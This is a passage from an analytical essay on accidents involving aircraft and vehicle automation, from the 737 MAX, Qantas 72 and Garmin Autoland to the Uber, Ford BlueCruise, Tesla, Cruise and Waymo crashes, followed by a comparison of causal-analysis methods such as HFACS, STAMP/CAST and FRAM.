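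The crew were right to cut off the electric power, but they did so after two activations, when the aircraft was already flying very fast. They had left on the autothrottle, which controls engine power, although the procedure for a shaking column included turning it off. At high speed, air pressing on the tail made the trim wheel too stiff to turn. Jafarli and Al-Douri classify the first officer's remark that the wheel was not working as a misjudgement, because he did not recognise that speed was the cause. This seems harsh, because the crew could not use the wheel at that moment, and restoring electric power was an understandable attempt to raise the nose another way.

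After both Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the NTSB said it was concerned that the pilots had not responded as Boeing's safety analysis assumed they would. FAA guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions but gave no clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts might affect a crew. Indonesia's investigators found that multiple alerts, repeated MCAS activations and radio calls had added to the Lion Air crew's workload. The investigators thought Boeing had started the chain of events, but according to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), they listed nine contributing factors and thought the crash would not have happened without the other factors.

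The official bodies disagreed more sharply about Ethiopian 302. Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737 8* (2022) quotes the transport minister, Dagmawit Moges, who attributed the crash to a failed sensor and to MCAS repeatedly pushing the nose down. The NTSB replied that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. It also objected to the finding that crews lacked documentation on MCAS, since Boeing had sent information to every operator four months earlier. Aviation Week quotes its argument that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered.

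France's accident investigation agency, the BEA (2023), agreed with Ethiopia about MCAS's role but wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's performance before MCAS first activated. In the BEA's view, inadequate actions and poor coordination in this phase contributed to the accident (quoted in Flightradar24). This criticism is partly justified, because the autothrottle was already increasing the speed that later made the trim wheel immovable.

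The NTSB criticized both the crew and the design assumptions, and the two criticisms are compatible. A better response might have saved the aircraft, but a manufacturer cannot count on one from every crew that faces a false stall warning and conflicting instruments. Written instructions are also a weak substitute for practice, and Air France 447 was earlier evidence of this. Boeing later redesigned MCAS.

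### Sudden pitch-downs on Qantas 72 and JetBlue 1230

The 737 MAX pilots had several minutes to counteract the software, but on Qantas 72 and JetBlue 1230 the dangerous movement was over within seconds.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. It had three units that measured airspeed, angle of attack and other flight data. At 04:40:26 UTC, one of them began sending brief false values, or spikes, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report. The unit was probably attaching the label for one measurement to the value of another, so the aircraft's computers might have received another measurement as the angle of attack. The unit still marked its airspeed and angle-of-attack data as valid.

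To guard against bad readings, the flight-control computers compared the three angle-of-attack values and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those differed from the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This usually worked well, but it could fail when one unit produced several spikes 1.2 seconds apart, because another false value could arrive just as the computers stopped using the remembered one.

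The autopilot disconnected and the crew received numerous warnings, most of them false. At 04:42:27 the computers pitched the nose down for less than two seconds. The aircraft lost 650 feet, and the force threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed at 04:45:08. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their belts unfastened.

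The pilots could not have known that a pitch-down was coming. Afterwards, they suspected there might be more, diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia, and landed at 05:32. The ATSB judged their response timely and appropriate.

The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on these aircraft types in which the design flaw had affected the flight path. This was within the permitted rate for a failure with such consequences, so the system met its safety target even though the failure injured more than a hundred people. The aircraft maker's reviews and tests had not fully considered frequent data spikes from a single unit.

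On 30 October 2025, JetBlue 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, and the crew diverted to Tampa. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the NTSB's records, lists minor injuries to 22 people, 18 passengers and four flight attendants. Earlier accounts gave lower counts. The other 102 people on board were unhurt.

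The official notification in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* describes an uncontrolled pitch-down of four to five seconds, which the autopilot then corrected, having stayed engaged throughout. The pitch-down probably occurred as control switched from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) to another. These computers move surfaces on the tail and wings. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the airline's defect report identified the second ELAC as faulty. The pilots did not need to take over, and doing so in time to prevent the injuries would have been difficult.

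Airbus told airlines that an ELAC (elevator aileron computer) with a particular version of software was vulnerable to solar flares. A high-energy particle can corrupt data by flipping a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or the reverse. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the resulting movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits. Regulators ordered replacements or modifications before the next flight, and the recall covered about 6,000 aircraft.

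The source of any such particle is disputed. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian centre that monitors solar activity, notes that the Sun was not producing a burst of high-energy protons at the time. A cosmic ray from beyond the solar system is therefore more plausible. Nautilus' *Extreme Space Weather Could Delay Your Next Flight* links the incident to the solar activity that produced auroras late that year, but it also quotes a University of Surrey researcher who refers to cosmic radiation. The strong solar storm that disturbed the atmosphere that November came 12 days after the flight, so it cannot have caused the event.

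The evidence for radiation of either kind is indirect. SIDC reports that Airbus tested various causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything else it had considered. This is reasonable grounds for precaution, but does not prove that a particle struck the computer. The ATSB was more guarded about Qantas 72. It found the other possible triggers unlikely but had too little evidence to determine whether a particle was involved. (SIDC says that the ATSB thought a particle strike extremely unlikely, which goes further than the ATSB's own summary.)

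The NTSB released its preliminary report on JetBlue 1230 on 29 January 2026. In its published account, the NTSB lists the ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor, based on an Airbus assessment, and says the investigation is still under way. It does not specify whether the Sun or a cosmic ray was the source of the suspected data corruption. For software design, the source matters less than whether one corrupted value can move the aircraft's controls.

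### Autoland takes over from conscious pilots (2025)

Garmin's Emergency Autoland can fly an aircraft to a suitable airport, land it, stop it and shut down its engines. A 1999 Learjet crash inspired the system, according to The Air Current. The jet lost cabin pressure, and its pilots did not answer controllers for nearly four hours before it hit the ground.

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it lost cabin pressure. The two pilots, the only people on board, put on their oxygen masks. The aircraft's emergency descent and Autoland systems then engaged automatically. The pilots decided to leave them on, and the aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. It was the first use of Autoland in a real emergency.

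Garmin's Emergency Autoland system falsely broadcast that the pilots were incapacitated. It also correctly announced the runway it had selected and gave the time remaining until landing. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* reports that the tower controller told another pilot that a King Air without a working radio had an emergency, then cleared the King Air to land on any runway in case its crew could hear. The controller expected the aircraft to stop on the runway and told other traffic that the airport was closed.

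The pilots could speak on the emergency frequency, where another pilot heard someone in what sounded like an oxygen mask report a loss of pressure. But the pilots apparently could not change frequency without cancelling Autoland, so the controller planned for an unresponsive crew while two conscious pilots monitored the landing. The mistake led to extra caution in this case, but in another emergency it could stop a controller from asking what the pilots intended or suggesting a better route.

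The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, gave several reasons for the crew's choice to leave Autoland on. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. Autoland also could not be partly disengaged, so they could not take back the radio while it flew the aircraft. The company said that the pilots were ready to resume control if the system malfunctioned, and it relied on a rule that lets the pilot in command depart from other rules in an emergency. Another argument for leaving the system on at first is that Autoland would already have been flying if a mask had failed and a pilot had passed out.

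The case against starts with Autoland's FAA certification, which Garmin obtained on the assumption that the pilots could do nothing and a crash was otherwise likely. This allowed Autoland to meet a lower standard of reliability than the automatic landing systems on airliners. The flight manual limits its use to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, though the FAA accepts its use by pilots who are partly incapacitated. Autoland cannot abandon a landing and go around for another attempt, and The Air Current found that the manual did not mention this limitation. Pilots supervising the system might therefore have expected it to be able to go around.

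An anonymous reader who commented on Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* criticised the route Autoland flew. The reader calculated that Autoland kept the unpressurised aircraft at about 18,000 feet for ten minutes while crossing the mountains, although there was lower ground to the west and north-west, and then took six more minutes to descend to 10,000 feet. The reader accepted that engaging the system early could make sense, but doubted that the crew was prepared to take over. These figures are one person's estimates, and the reader did not have to decide in cloud with an unexplained failure.

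On this evidence, leaving Autoland on immediately after the pressure loss is easier to defend than leaving it on until landing. The safe landing does not settle whether the pilots were right to leave it on, because one success is weak evidence of a system's reliability. The FAA opened an investigation, and the pilots had not publicly explained their decision when The Air Current wrote about the event. Garmin said it was learning from the event. The magazine observed that if the landing had gone badly, people would almost certainly have blamed the pilots for using the system, whether or not they had the information to supervise it.

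### How much time and information each crew had

| Flight | Time to respond | Useful information | Missing or misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | 46 seconds from autopilot disconnection to the continuous stall warning | Pitch, altitude and thrust | No clear message about the airspeed fault; a stall warning that stopped and started |
| Lion Air 610 | 13 minutes from take-off to impact | Instruments fed by the other sensor | MCAS absent from the manuals; an incomplete record of the earlier fault |
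| Ethiopian 302 | A few minutes from take-off to impact | Boeing's written instructions; the first officer's instruments | A false stall warning; no alert that the sensors disagreed |
| Qantas 72 | Two minutes from the first false data to the first pitch-down | The autopilot's disconnection | Mostly false warnings; no sign of an approaching pitch-down |
| JetBlue 1230 | Four to five seconds until the autopilot corrected the pitch | A computer fault message | No reported warning before the pitch-down |
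| King Air with Autoland | At least 19 minutes, from one of the system's broadcasts to landing | Knowledge that Autoland was flying and where it was going | Little in the manual about how Autoland could fail |

Having more time did not reliably lead to a better outcome. The Qantas pilots could not have prevented the first pitch-down, but the computers' command ended by itself and left them with an aircraft they could fly. The Air France pilots had more than four minutes before impact, but the aircraft left its safe flying conditions in less than one. After that, the rapid fall and an alarm that kept changing would have competed for the crew's attention with anything the captain thought to ask for on his return.

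The captain had missed the start of the emergency, and his co-pilots could tell him only that they had lost control and did not understand why.

A warning was also useful only if the crew could judge whether to believe it. The pilots of Air France 447 did not act on a genuine stall warning, while the one on Ethiopian 302 was false and never stopped. A rule to always trust stall warnings, or always distrust them, would have helped one crew and harmed the other. Both crews needed a quick way to check the warning against a source that did not depend on the same faulty data.

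Lion Air 610 is the closest comparison between two crews, because the same aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight. The earlier crew landed, so the fault was survivable. But KNKT found that their entry in the defect record was incomplete and that nobody corrected the fault. The Lion Air 610 crew took off with the same sensor and without a full account of the problems on the previous flight.

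## Road crashes of supervised and driverless vehicles

Airline pilots train for emergencies and usually work in pairs. The person supervising an automated car is normally alone, often has no special training, and may have only a few seconds to act. In Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia, that person sat behind the wheel and was supposed to be watching the road. In another Texas crash, a driver overrode the software. Driverless cars have nobody at the wheel, so any human help is remote. The NTSB's findings are final for the Uber and Ford crashes but preliminary for the Tesla crash and Waymo's school-bus cases.

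### The Uber test car in Tempe (2018)

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing an automated driving system in a modified Volvo on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

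The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
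| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted where an object would go from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions, so it kept losing the evidence that a person was crossing the road, even though the sensors were tracking her.

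At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to step in, but the software did not alert her. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. It calculated that hard braking could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

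When the delay began, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. Police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which by a rough calculation would stop it in about 68 feet. Full braking at once might therefore have stopped the car just short of the pedestrian, or hit her at low speed if the brakes took a moment to respond. However, Uber limited its software to gentler braking that built up gradually. By the same rough calculation, a car braking at once within those limits would still have hit her at more than 30 mph.

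The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving. This left the operator as the main defence in an emergency. Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake. She was streaming a television show on her phone, which lay at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and up again about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

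The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

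Uber seems more responsible than the word "contributing" suggests. Its test cars had previously carried two operators, but the company removed the second. It filmed the remaining operators but rarely checked the recordings. The operator seriously breached her duties by watching television, and the limits of human attention do not excuse that. But automation complacency was predictable, and Uber had removed most of the safeguards that could have protected the pedestrian when an operator looked away.

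### Two Fords that hit stopped cars (2024)

Ford's BlueCruise steers and controls speed on approved highways. In its hands-free mode, drivers may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road. A camera on the steering column tracks their eyes and head to check that they do.

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode drove into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. The recorders showed no braking or evasive steering by either driver or either car, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

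On the night of 24 February, a Honda was stationary in the centre lane of a straight, lit stretch of Interstate 10 in San Antonio. Investigators could not establish why it had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was probably nearly four times the legal limit. The driver of an approaching Ford had a clear view of the Honda for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at his speed. Another driver ahead of him had changed lanes in time to avoid it. The Ford driver told police that he saw "a black thing, and that's about all". He had been following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and otherwise looked at the screen.

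At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a broken-down Toyota Prius stood in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Ford approached at about 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB estimated its driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal limit of 0.08. At her speed she could have seen the Elantra for about 5 seconds, compared with almost 8 at the speed limit. She may have had less time, because a car ahead of her swerved around the stopped vehicles and could have hidden them until then. The NTSB could not tell whether it had, because the Ford recorded only the last two seconds of traffic data.

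Ford's monitoring system classified both drivers as attentive in the final five seconds before the crashes. It gave its first alert when a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the count. The San Antonio driver looked at his screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, so he triggered no alert in the final five seconds, although he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. In Philadelphia, a photograph from the monitoring camera shows the driver facing forward and holding what appears to be a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The system could not distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at an object held in front of the road.

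Both drivers had received earlier alerts to look up. The San Antonio driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact. At the time of the second, the Honda was about 880 feet ahead and in view. He apparently looked up and soon went back to the screen. A driver who looks up so briefly is unlikely to notice something unexpected. In a laboratory study by Kosovicheva and colleagues, which the NTSB cites, people who saw brief clips of driving missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the clips contained one.

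The cars did not brake partly because, above 65 mph, Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles. BlueCruise still permitted hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or bridge for a stopped car, and Ford feared that braking unnecessarily would endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limitation.

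Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, could operate at any speed above 3 mph, but only when the camera and radar data together indicated a hazard with high confidence. In Philadelphia, braking required the highest confidence level, 5, but the system registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle at level 0, with 0.4 seconds left before impact. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, far too late to help. Ford told investigators that it would not expect braking systems of that generation to respond to a stationary vehicle in such conditions.

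Ford and Uber both limited automatic braking to avoid false alarms. The concern is reasonable, because a car that stops suddenly on a motorway can cause a crash. However, the more hazards a car does not brake for, the more it depends on the driver, and the more important the system that checks the driver's attention becomes.

### Overreliance and Ford's reply

The NTSB attributed both crashes to drivers who failed to respond because they were distracted and relied too much on the automation. In San Antonio, the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed. In Philadelphia, the NTSB also blamed the effects of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis. The driver's speed contributed to that crash, as did Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run without the feature that would have limited the car's speed.

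The evidence of overreliance is stronger in the San Antonio crash than in the Philadelphia one. The San Antonio driver was not visibly drunk, had driven nearly 12,000 miles in the car and seemed to understand BlueCruise. The NTSB argues that drivers learn from experience which situations the system usually handles, and then stop paying close attention in those situations. A quiet, straight motorway would be one of them. But a driver following directions on a screen might have looked away too long even without automation. In Philadelphia, a drunk driver with a phone might well have crashed in an ordinary car. Investigators interviewed neither driver and inferred overreliance from their behaviour. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted by WTOP, thinks that people who are allowed to take their hands off the wheel will probably also stop concentrating on driving.

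In *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Skores reports that Ford said it remained committed to safety and would seriously consider the recommendations. Ford also noted that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise".

No part appears to have broken, so Ford has a point. But its reply doesn't resolve the problem that the cars were working as designed while heading for stationary vehicles they were unlikely to detect. Both were on roads that Ford had approved for hands-free driving, and a driver could easily take that approval as a promise that the car can cope with what happens there.

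Final reports can also correct early accounts. Shortly before the NTSB's hearing, WTOP reported that a driver who avoided the Honda had told investigators that its tail and hazard lights were not working. The final report says only that she did not recall seeing any lights. After examining the bulbs and police video, the NTSB concluded that at least some of the lights were probably on.

### What the recorders missed

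Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

The module that should have stored the San Antonio car's sensor data and road images recorded nothing of the crash. Ford suggested that it had lost power, but the hazard lights were flashing afterwards, so the car still had some power. Investigators needed Ford's help and a special tool from the monitoring system's supplier to read the data that survived. The NTSB says that without this help, neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

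Drivers' accounts cannot fill such gaps. According to Ford's notes, the San Antonio driver said he was "definitely paying attention to the road", although the car had recorded that his eyes were mostly on the screen.

### The Tesla driver who pressed the accelerator (2026)

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight on at the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, where traffic has to turn right. It crashed into a house and killed a woman inside. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the driver told police he had turned on the self-driving software. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers and controls speed, but the driver remains responsible for the car.

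Three days later, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on artificial intelligence, gave a different account on the social network X. He wrote that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, had reached 73 mph, and was still pressing it after the crash. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes his post and reports that Tesla itself did not respond to a request for comment.

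The preliminary findings, published on 15 July in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), support the main part of Elluswamy's account. Data from the car indicated that the driver had engaged the software and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit. The NTSB did not address whether the pedal stayed down afterwards.

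The driver's statement was therefore misleading, but not necessarily a lie. He had turned the software on and may have believed that it was still in control. A driver can control the speed while the software is on, because he can override it with one foot. The helmsman of the John S. McCain had a related problem, since he could not see that control of the rudder had moved to another console.

Pedal data cannot show why the driver pressed the accelerator. He might have meant to accelerate, or mistaken the accelerator for the brake. If he meant to brake because he thought the car would miss the turn, a perceived failure could have led to a real emergency, as on the Manawanui. No published evidence supports one of these explanations over the others. The Associated Press wrote that the findings suggested the software was not to blame. That is reasonable for the burst of speed, but in July the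 NTSB had not determined the probable cause and was still investigating every aspect of the crash.

In this case, an independent body obtained the data and published the central fact within four weeks, which does not always happen. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes in Florida and Arizona in October 2025. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla confirmed in its reports to the US regulator that driver assistance was engaged and that the cars were at 0 mph. It withheld the description of each crash and the software version as confidential business information, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software or the drivers stopped the cars.

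### The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian (2023)

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

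In its recall notice that November, Cruise explained that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and so tried to pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was. Pulling over is often the right fallback, but here it was based on a wrong diagnosis and caused further injury. No remote worker approved the manoeuvre. At 7.7 mph a car covers 20 feet in about two seconds, so even someone watching live would have had little chance to stop it.

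Cruise's account to the authorities made matters worse. Its staff met regulators the day after the crash and relied on video to show the dragging, without pointing it out. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, reported in January 2024 that poor internet connections had probably prevented some regulators from seeing the dragging clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

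Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The car had recorded what happened, but investigators also needed the company to disclose it.

### Wrong and late answers from remote workers

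In Austin, Texas, a request for remote assistance ended with one of Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passing a school bus.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the worker replied. Nobody was hurt.

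The software had stopped the car correctly and sent the worker a sensible question, so the immediate mistake was the worker's. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not explained why the worker answered as they did or what the cameras showed them. The wording may have contributed, because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and a worker with doubts about either could have answered "No". The car also needed only one person's answer to set off past a bus that was loading children. Asking for a second opinion, or waiting until the stop arms had folded away, would have caused little delay.

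Other cases may have had different causes. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, after a news report of one passing a bus in Atlanta. Talk1370 reports that the NTSB later added another Austin incident, from 25 March 2026, to its own investigation. Waymo had already changed its software before the January incident. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether that change had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Neither regulator has published a final finding or said how many of the incidents involved a remote worker.

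The drivers in Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia had at most about 5 to 12 seconds to respond, and every second of inattention brought them closer to a collision. The Austin worker could have taken longer without making a crash more likely, because the Waymo car was stationary, though the NTSB has not published how long the reply took. But the worker had to judge an unfamiliar street from more than a thousand miles away, using what the car sent, while a driver could have looked directly at the bus.

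Remote workers also have to deal with more than one car. A single car can usually wait for help, but when hundreds request it at once, the waiting cars obstruct traffic. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said that its cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. By its account, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to congestion.

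## How analysts find causes in a crew of people and machines

The report of the Court of Inquiry into the Manawanui, published by the New Zealand Defence Force, defines a direct cause as something without which the accident would not have happened. It distinguishes direct causes from contributing factors, which only made the accident more likely, and aggravating factors, which made the outcome worse.

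These definitions leave much to the analyst's judgment. The ship would not have hit the reef if the officer of the watch had switched off the autopilot, but it might also have stayed clear if the autopilot's state had been impossible to overlook on the bridge. The main methods of causal analysis differ in which kind of cause they lead an analyst to look for.

### Holes in the defences: Reason and HFACS

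The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as a stack of layers, such as equipment design, training, supervision and the operator's own checks. Every layer has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up, which is why people call this the "Swiss cheese" model. In this model, the holes are the causes of the accident. Reason distinguished active failures, the mistakes people make just before an accident, from latent failures, the older weaknesses behind them.

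The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) turns the model into a set of categories at four levels: unsafe acts (errors or rule violations), preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) reported that human error had played a part in 70 to 80% of aviation accidents. Most reporting systems, however, were not based on a theory of error, so their records gave little help in choosing remedies. A training text, *HFACS Reading Assignement*, argues that most mishaps come from the same few holes, so an organisation that knows them can look for them before the next accident. According to Sluss in *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System 8.0*, US Department of Defense investigators have used the system since 2011, and its purpose is to find flaws in safety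 management rather than in individuals.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random. The Uber crash in Tempe supports this criticism, because Uber had deliberately disabled one defence, the Volvo's own emergency braking, at the times when the car most needed it.

### Inadequate control: STAMP and CAST

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued that new technology was changing how accidents happen and that explanations of them had to change too. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure of control. Thomas (2018) draws the model's basic unit as a loop in which a controller acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It chooses its actions using a "process model", its internal representation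 of the state of the process. If the process model is wrong, an action that makes sense according to it can be dangerous.

An accident can happen even when each machine works as its maker intended. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver and autopilot both did, but the autopilot did not respond to the receiver's warning. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson therefore looks for causes in the communication between controllers, as well as in each controller, the equipment it acts through and the surrounding conditions.

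CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies STAMP to past accidents. The analyst diagrams who controls what, sets out each controller's responsibility for safety, and asks why its actions seemed right at the time. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warn against "root cause seduction", in which investigators settle on an operator's error or a broken part. This gives them an illusion of control, but they treat only symptoms and the same accident happens again.

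### The Manawanui in CAST

The two azimuth thrusters are at the bottom of the Manawanui's control structure. Either the autopilot or the bridge team can direct them, and the bridge team chooses which. The bridge receives the ship's heading and speed as feedback. The captain gives the bridge team its orders. Ashore, a headquarters assigns the ship's tasks, a seaworthiness board reviews whether the ship is fit for them, and a training command supplies the crew. "Training command" here covers all the shore organisations that trained, posted and prepared the crew. Orders, people and approvals pass down this structure, and reports and records pass back up.

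A machine's "belief" is only the set of values its software is using. Some of the human beliefs below are inferred from the Court's findings.

| Controller | Responsibility | Feedback | Mistaken belief | Why it made sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Hold the selected heading | The ship's heading | 340° was still the heading the crew wanted | Nobody had changed the heading or the mode, and moving the thruster controls did neither |
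| Bridge team | Keep clear of the reef, turn after each survey line, choose the mode | Heading, speed and the ship's response to the controls | The ship was in manual control; then, the thrusters had failed | The same controls had worked on the previous turn |
| Training command | Put qualified people in each post and prepare the ship for its tasks | Training records, endorsements and reports of unfinished preparation | The officers were ready, and later training would close any gaps | The officer of the watch held an endorsement, and the navy expected to make up missed preparation later |

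The Court's reconstruction of events makes the bridge team's beliefs easier to understand. The ship had switched between autopilot and manual control four times in nine minutes, so the officer had to remember which change came last. A thruster defect had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand a week earlier, and 71 seconds before the ship first failed to respond to a command, the officer and his supervisor had been discussing machinery breakdown drills. A thruster failure would have come easily to mind, although none of this proves why they suspected one.

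If a ship keeps its heading when an officer orders a turn, its thrusters may have failed or its autopilot may still be on. The feedback the crew relied on did not show which. A CAST analyst would therefore want to know how the bridge displayed whether the autopilot was on, and what officers saw when they moved the disconnected controls.

The ship's own copies of the emergency card are not available, but the New Zealand Defence Force's *Manawanui Bridge Check Off Cards* (2025) reproduces the version in the navy's navigation manual. The card is titled "Thruster failure". Its first step is an announcement to the whole ship that a thruster has been lost, and only after that does it list the steps to "take ship in hand" and test the thruster. It does not mention the autopilot by name. A crew following the card in order would therefore announce the wrong diagnosis before testing it. Something similar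 happened without the card after the grounding, when the captain ordered the crew to announce a machinery breakdown.

Training command had the equivalent of a silent failure. The officer of the watch held an endorsement they had not earned, and anyone who relied on it was misled without warning. The Court also found that the navy had accepted unfinished preparation because it expected a later activity to make up for it, but that activity never took place.

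### The same facts in HFACS and FRAM

An HFACS analyst would sort the findings by level, perhaps like this:

| Level | Findings about the Manawanui |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Leaving the autopilot on; deciding that the thrusters had failed; not following the card |
| Preconditions | Haste; a question that the officer said had distracted him; missing thruster training |
| Unsafe supervision | A supervisor with no endorsement for the ship and no clearly defined role |
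| Organisational influences | 20 reported personnel deficiencies against a crew of 45; no approval for surveying; no complete programme of preparatory exercises since the ship entered service |

The coding shows how much of the accident stemmed from levels of the organization above the officer of the watch. It also uses standard terms, so the navy could count how many of its accidents involved a poorly prepared supervisor, whereas CAST does not provide such a count.

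HFACS covers the machine in less detail. Later versions include a category for the technological environment, where an analyst could record that the controls were confusing, but this category does not show how a particular display led to a particular belief. A list of categories also loses the connections between events. A control loop makes it easier to see, for example, how a reasonable order for full power astern came to speed the ship towards the reef.

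Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from ordinary work. The analyst lists the functions that the work requires, such as "select the steering mode" and "turn the ship", and describes each one's input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and available time. The analyst then asks how each function normally varies and how the variations might combine. In FRAM, a cause is a combination of these variations, none of which has to be an error. Some variation comes from what Hollnagel calls the trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, explains that people must always balance the time they spend preparing for a task against the time they spend doing it.

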